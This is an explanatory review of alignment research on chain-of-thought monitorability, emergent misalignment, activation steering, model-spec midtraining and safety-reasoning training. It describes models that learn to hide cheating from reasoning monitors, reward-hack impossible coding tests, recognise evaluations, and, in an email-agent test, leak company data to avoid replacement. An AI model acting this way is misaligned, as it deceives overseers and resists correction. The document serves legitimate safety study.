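Researchers can compare what a model writes with what it does only if it writes down what it is considering, a property OpenAI calls monitorability. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that a model is more monitorable if it states its intention to cheat in its chain of thought than if it leaves that intention out.

Training can destroy this property by accident. During reinforcement learning, automated graders score a model's attempts at a task. If a grader reads the reasoning and takes off points when the model says it will cheat, the model can earn more reward either by not cheating or by cheating without saying so.

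Suppose that all attempts at a programming task pass its tests, and that the grader takes off 3 points only when the reasoning admits to cheating. With β at 1, the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective divides the probability of each attempt that admits to cheating by about 20, before rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1.

| Kind of attempt | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
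| Honest | 20% | 46.5% |
| Cheats and says so | 60% | 6.9% |
| Cheats without saying so | 20% | 46.5% |

Training reduces cheating from 80% of attempts to about 53%, but silent cheating, which the reasoning doesn't reveal, more than doubles. The share of cheats that a reader could catch from the reasoning falls from three in four to about one in eight. If the grader instead recognised cheating from the model's actions and penalised silent and open cheating equally, total cheating would fall to about 17%, and a reader could still catch three in four cheats.

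A grader that reads the chain of thought can train a model to filter what it writes there. From the text alone, that model would look the same as one whose values had shaped its plan.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Its guidelines include keeping the model's step-by-step reasoning away from automated graders so that models don't learn to evade monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. They also recommend penalising models that exploit their test environments, which developers can do based on the models' actions.

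OpenAI accidentally exposed chains of thought to graders in some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models, then investigated whether this had made the models harder to monitor. Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agrees with the company's analysis. So exposing chains of thought to a grader doesn't always make models measurably harder to monitor, perhaps because the effect depends on how often the grader penalises the reasoning.

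Hiding the reasoning from graders may not be enough to keep it informative. OpenAI's earlier study, *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, reported that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did no clear harm to monitorability. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) is less reassuring. It measures how much a model can do without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning says. Better pretraining and some architectural changes increased the ability to reason without writing, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over the written reasoning. The researchers call these measures imperfect proxies, but expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable.

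The guideline has a drawback, because rewarding safe reasoning is also the most direct way to train values into it. Sun and colleagues trained a model this way, and its written reasoning scored much better for safety. Because the reward depended on that text, we can't tell from the score how much of the improvement was in the model's thinking and how much only in what it wrote.

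## Training that changes more than the output

An output gate built for one kind of request should have little effect on others, so a gate that catches bad medical advice shouldn't stop a model from cheating on a programming test. If training on medical conversations also reduces cheating in code, it has probably changed something that both tasks use. That would be better evidence for premise 3 than a refusal, which a gate can also produce.

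### Health conversations and honest code

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues ran this kind of experiment at OpenAI in 2026 and described it in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They generated conversations in twelve domains to test fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. Each conversation came with a list of what a good response should do. In one, a warehouse director wants brighter status lights on 620 robots before a VIP visit in 50 minutes, which would mean updating the robots' firmware while most of them are in use. A good response finds a workaround, or updates a few idle robots in a way that staff can reverse.

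The team replaced 5% of the data in an ordinary reinforcement-learning run with these conversations and rewarded the model for showing the traits. They trained a comparison model on ordinary data alone, using the same amount of compute. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 separately built evaluations of deception, cheating, safety and health advice, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines.

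The test of transfer used another model, for which the 5% consisted only of health conversations. It beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On programming tasks that nobody can solve without cheating, its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400, where higher means less cheating. A model trained without any health or science conversations also improved on health evaluations.

A control run used the same multi-domain conversations but rewarded general helpfulness. It didn't significantly improve results on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas rewarding the traits improved results on seven. The improvements therefore depended on what was rewarded, not only on exposure to the conversations.

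More frequent refusal explains only part of the result. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment evaluations, up from 13.2%, and 2.7% of the time in everyday chat, up from 1.5%. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only prompts that neither model refused, the trait-trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations. It also did better on a software engineering benchmark, solving 30.5% of the problems compared with 23.4% for the comparison model.

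This is probably the best evidence that alignment training can influence computation broadly, but it is all behavioural, with no examination of the network's internals. Many of the evaluations are also internal to OpenAI. On the 16 evaluations built from real user data, the average gain was only 3.6 points. The gain may have been smaller there because the model had partly learned to recognise tests.

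The team also tried to steer the models towards bad conduct by adding an instruction to the prompt. The table gives average scores on five health and mental-health evaluations.

| Added instruction | Comparison model | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Give misleading medical guidance | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Give disallowed mental-health responses | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Give careful medical guidance | 0.483 | 0.548 |

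Under the misleading medical instruction, the comparison model lost nearly two-thirds of its score, while the trait-trained model lost about a quarter. The two models responded equally well to the instruction to be careful, so the trait-trained model had not simply learned to ignore instructions.

This tests premise 4, because the harmful instructions are a form of elicitation. But the test covered only health and mental health, and health was among the training domains, so it doesn't show that the resistance transfers to unfamiliar subjects. Jagadeesh and colleagues call for stronger prompt attacks.

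Repeated sampling would be a harder test. If the score on the impossible programming tasks is the share of attempts without a cheat, training on health conversations reduced cheating from about 86% of attempts to 60%. If the rate is also the same for every task, a programmer who keeps sampling until a program passes would still always end up with a cheat, after fewer than two attempts on average.

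### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) had earlier found a harmful version of this transfer. They fine-tuned models on programming requests answered with insecure code, and the models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming, for example by giving harmful advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and it appears in answers to ordinary questions, without a clever prompt.

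The effect varies by question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report that a model's activations on a test question before the narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. So the bad behavior probably didn't come entirely from the fine-tuning, but depended partly on how the model already represented each question.

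Emergent misalignment supports premise 3 in one respect. Training on insecure code changed how models answered medical questions, even though the code never involved such questions, so training can alter a computation that it never directly exercised. The health experiment suggests that alignment training could make similar changes for the better.

Narrow fine-tuning may change something quite simple inside a model. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) took activation patterns derived from a narrowly fine-tuned model and added them to the original model. The original model then gave harmful answers on many unrelated subjects, even though its weights had not changed. A low-dimensional part of these patterns captured much of the effect.

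A control like this would count as conditioning, since many later computations could depend on its setting. But it would also be a single point of failure, because changing its setting could worsen conduct in medicine, code and finance at once, whereas separate gates for each domain would have to fail one by one.

The steering result is weaker evidence for such a control than it first appears, because Cao and colleagues tested their models on requests for harmful content, and the added patterns may mainly have weakened refusal. They cite earlier work in which even random patterns did that. Other OpenAI research, summarised by Jagadeesh and colleagues, is better evidence. Pushing a model along internal directions associated with toxic or adversarial characters increased misconduct on a wide range of tasks, and reactivating features associated with a helpful assistant could realign a misaligned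 model.

One experiment suggests that fine-tuning does more than turn a single trait up or down. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. The researchers then steered the model towards honesty, using a direction taken from the model before fine-tuning. Two versions of this method reduced the misaligned rate to 24.2% and 20.8%. They also raised the model's score on a separate honesty test from 46.2% to 79.4% and 74.6% respectively, well above the 56.3% it scored before fine-tuning. Over a fifth of its answers were still misaligned despite this higher honesty score, so the fine-tuning must have changed something besides honesty.

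Whether an ordinary prompt can move such a control as far as these interventions did is an open question.

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether their training limits emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models to give bad medical advice. On a health benchmark, the trait-trained model's score fell by 0.31, almost as much as the comparison model's drop of 0.35. On a general test of misalignment, the trait-trained model's score fell by only 0.08, compared with 0.36 for the comparison model. The trait-trained model had learned to give bad medical advice, but the effect spread much less to other subjects. However, the comparison model in this test hadn't gone through any reinforcement learning, so any long reinforcement-learning run might produce the same resistance.

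### What persona selection predicts under elicitation

Marks, Lindsey and Olah's persona account, on which alignment training selects and refines one of the characters a network learned to simulate, can explain transfer in both directions. If a network tracks what kind of character is writing, then an answer in the training data is also evidence about the character. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

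new odds of a careless character = old odds × P(answer | careless) / P(answer | careful)

Suppose the network initially treats a careful assistant as 99 times as likely as a careless one, and that the careless character writes insecure code in half of its answers and the careful one in 1%. Each insecure answer in training multiplies the odds of the careless character by 50, so they rise to about 1 to 2 after one answer and about 25 to 1 after two. The careless character also gives careless medical advice, so answers about medicine get worse even though the training included no medical examples. These numbers are invented, and a network need not calculate anything this explicitly.

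The persona account predicts conditioning when a user asks for longer reasoning about an ordinary request. On this account, the same character does the reasoning and writes the answer, so its values should affect the plan. Ri and colleagues found that models mostly settle whether to refuse by the end of the prompt. This fits the idea that the character is chosen early, though it also fits simpler explanations.

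Prompting is more dangerous on this account because the text of a prompt is also evidence about the character. In the example above, two insecure answers in a few-shot prompt could shift the odds within that conversation just as two training examples would. A long chain of thought could have a similar effect. If the model takes a small forbidden shortcut early on, every later pass is conditioned on text from a character that takes shortcuts, which makes further misconduct more likely.

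Repeated sampling draws from whatever mixture of characters remains, so a user who takes enough samples will probably get some from the careless one.

How much this matters depends on how firmly training has established the assistant. Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that a few steps of supervised fine-tuning may bring out a persona only shallowly, while reinforcement learning on beneficial traits entrenches it. In the example, entrenchment would mean higher starting odds. If the careful assistant starts out 9,999 times more likely than the alternative, it is still about four times more likely after two insecure answers. Their results with harmful instructions are consistent with entrenchment, but they measured only behavior, so the results can't show that a persona was responsible. They also warn that developers could entrench an undesirable persona in the same way.

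### Documents that change what fine-tuning teaches

If training examples are evidence about a character, their effect should depend on what the model already expects of that character. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed this using model specs, which are developers' written descriptions of how their models should behave. The researchers, working with Anthropic, wrote two specs that explained the same cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. One attributed them to a concern for affordability and the other to a fondness for American things.

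One copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model trained on synthetic documents discussing the first spec, and another copy trained on documents discussing the second. Both copies then received identical fine-tuning on conversations expressing the cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models given only the documents and some general instruction training showed these values less strongly than models also trained on the cheese conversations.

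The models trained on the same conversations, so the conversations couldn't have determined which value each model learned. This clearly shows that a model can learn something more general than the outputs it trains on, and that earlier training can determine what it learns. It doesn't show whether the value acts on a plan or at the end, since choosing between two products hardly requires a plan.

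A second experiment bears more directly on safety. Each model acted as a company's email agent, encountered information that it might be replaced, and could prevent this through harmful actions such as leaking company data. The alignment fine-tuning had used only short, single-turn exchanges.

| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 68% | 54% |
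| Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The values carried over from chat to long tasks with tools, where Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young had expected them to fail. But the spec used here covered this very problem at length. It discussed fear of termination and the protection of goals, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The documents had therefore prepared the models for the temptation, even though the situation was new to them.

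The models in this experiment had already gone through instruction training when they were trained on the documents. The method normally comes before any chat training. In the online discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, someone who is apparently one of the researchers explains that they wanted to see whether it would help production models. The documents' advantage shrank with more fine-tuning. At the largest amount tested, 80,000 examples, fine-tuning Qwen3 on written reasoning brought harmful actions close to zero with or without the documents.

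Li and colleagues also found a difference in the models' reasoning. Models whose spec contained only rules sometimes reinterpreted those rules to justify a harmful action, in 20% of cases for Qwen2.5. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and explaining the values behind the rules reduced it to 2%. A gate on the final action wouldn't obviously produce this improvement, so the result is some of the better evidence that trained values can affect a plan.

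OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) had less encouraging results. It trained copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, on 230,000 synthetic documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. All copies then went through reasoning training. The copies differed as expected on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents. They showed no consistent difference on realistic chat and agent tests, and on one benchmark the copy trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did better. Later reinforcement learning had more effect than the documents.

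These results don't necessarily conflict. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, whereas Li and colleagues found that neither documents nor fine-tuning alone came close to the effect of both together. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, a follow-up that used Google's Gemini 3 Flash, also reports that chat fine-tuning after the documents effectively instilled traits that held in unfamiliar situations. The documents may guide how a model generalises from alignment examples but not be enough to sustain good conduct through a long period of other training. That matters for frontier models, which get a lot of reinforcement learning to improve their skills.

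Neither group of experiments tested elicitation directly. The email agent worked in conditions very different from those of its fine-tuning, but no user tried to talk it into misconduct, and nobody selected the most successful of many attempts.

### Training values into the reasoning

Instead of hoping that values reach the reasoning, developers can train on reasoning that applies them. OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment for its reasoning models in 2024. It works roughly as follows:

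1. A model without safety training receives a request together with the relevant safety policies, and writes out how they apply before it answers.
2. Developers remove the policies from the prompt but keep the reasoning and the answer.
3. They fine-tune the model on these examples, so that it learns to recall the policies without being shown them.
4. Reinforcement learning then rewards good application of the policies, as judged by a reward model that can read them.

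OpenAI reported better safety in situations outside the training data. It later used the method to discourage scheming, and covert rule-breaking fell sharply. Rare serious failures remained, and part of the improvement may have come from models recognising that they were being tested. The fine-tuned models in the email-agent table were trained with only a version of step 3, so the 48% and 14% are not fair measures of the full method.

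In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) train a model on safety reasoning that it generated itself. Their premise is that a model that complies with a harmful request may still be able to identify the request as harmful, much as Yin and colleagues argued from the refusal cliff. They put an instruction before each harmful request that labels it harmful and tells the model to refuse. The model generates reasoning and a refusal, and a separate classifier discards anything unsafe. They then remove the instruction and fine-tune the model on the remaining responses, along with its normal answers to harmless requests.

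They have a mathematical reason for using the model's own text. Let p be the original model's distribution over answers to a prompt, α the probability that an answer passes the safety filter, and p_safe the distribution of the answers that pass. For any distribution r that contains only passing answers,

KL( r ‖ p ) = −log α + KL( r ‖ p_safe )

This follows because p_safe is p divided by α on the passing answers. The last term is zero when r equals p_safe, so the smallest change that makes a model completely safe by the filter's standard is to keep its own safe answers in their original proportions. The KL divergence of that change is 0.51 if 60% of the model's answers pass, and 4.6 if only 1% pass. Copying another model's safe answers usually increases the divergence. The instruction to refuse also distorts the proportions somewhat, so on harmful requests the method only approximates the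 smallest change.

The table shows results for four of the seven models. Reasoning is the average score on four tests of mathematics and science.

| Model | Harmful answers on HarmBench, before → after | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 68.4% → 40.4% | 5.2% → 6.4% | 45.0% → 44.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 38.2% → 9.6% | 0.8% → 2.8% | 74.5% → 77.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.1% → 9.1% | 0.4% → 1.2% | 76.1% → 78.4% |
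| R1-Distill-8B | 52.3% → 27.1% | 0.4% → 1.6% | 67.7% → 67.6% |

Safety improved considerably, with little or no loss of reasoning ability or increase in unnecessary refusals. By contrast, when researchers trained Qwen3-4B to refuse without thinking first, it still gave harmful answers to 33% of the requests and refused 32% of the harmless ones.

Lee and colleagues also removed the reasoning from their own refusals before training. For R1-Distill-8B, the average of the harmful-answer and unnecessary-refusal rates rose from 19.1% to 33.7%, and the reasoning score fell by more than three points. This suggests that part of the training's benefit comes from the written safety reasoning. However, the smallest Qwen model became slightly safer without it.

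The safety figures may overstate the improvement, because classifiers from the same family, Llama Guard 3, both filtered the training data and judged which test answers were harmful. A model could therefore have learned to give harmful answers that these classifiers miss. On a test made up of jailbreak prompts, Qwen3-4B's rate of harmful answers fell from 43.0% to 7.5%. This is some evidence that the model resists adverse prompting, but the researchers sampled only one answer per prompt and did not test long conversations or agents.

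Sampling Qwen3-4B ten times per HarmBench request would leave the share of requests with at least one harmful answer at 9.6% if the model always fails on the same requests, but would raise it to about 64% if the model is equally likely to fail on every request.

### Values or surface features?

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) appears to count against this evidence that models learn general values. In one of its examples, someone keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain treatments, and all of those doctors happen to practise family medicine. An assistant might learn that this person values making informed decisions, or it might learn to recommend family doctors.

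The benchmark creates this kind of ambiguity on purpose. A model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices in which a user always prefers one value and one surface feature together, such as avoiding harm and a formal style. It then has to predict the user's choice when the pairing is reversed, so that the option with the preferred value has an informal style. A score of 1 means the model always follows the value, 0 means it always follows the surface feature, and guessing scores 0.5.

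The nine models averaged 0.30, and all scored below chance. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones, and more examples made almost no difference. The models did best on tradition, at 0.51, and followed most other values much less often.

These models learned from examples in the prompt, and their weights never changed. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure what alignment training instils, and it can't refute the results on reinforcement learning or model specs. The models also had to predict someone else's choices, and a model with excellent values of its own could still guess that a particular user likes formal language.

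A low score doesn't always mean the models were wrong, either. The examples fit both explanations equally well, and Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the choice that matches the value isn't always reasonable. They checked their materials with people in three studies, but none had people do the actual task, so there is no human score to compare with 0.30. The models did well when told which values the options represented, which suggests they had trouble inferring a value but not applying one.

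The benchmark is relevant to elicitation because few-shot prompting also requires a model to work out from examples what someone wants. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average from 0.30 to 0.25, apparently because their reasoning kept mentioning the surface features. Telling them to look for the underlying value raised the average only to 0.33. More reasoning therefore made these models rely more on surface features, although all nine date from mid-2025 or earlier and none was trained for long reasoning.

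The preferences in the cheese experiment also fitted more than one value, and documents explaining the reasons for those preferences determined which value the model learned. A useful next step would be to fine-tune models on the benchmark's ambiguous choices, with and without such documents, and see which value they follow when they reason at length.
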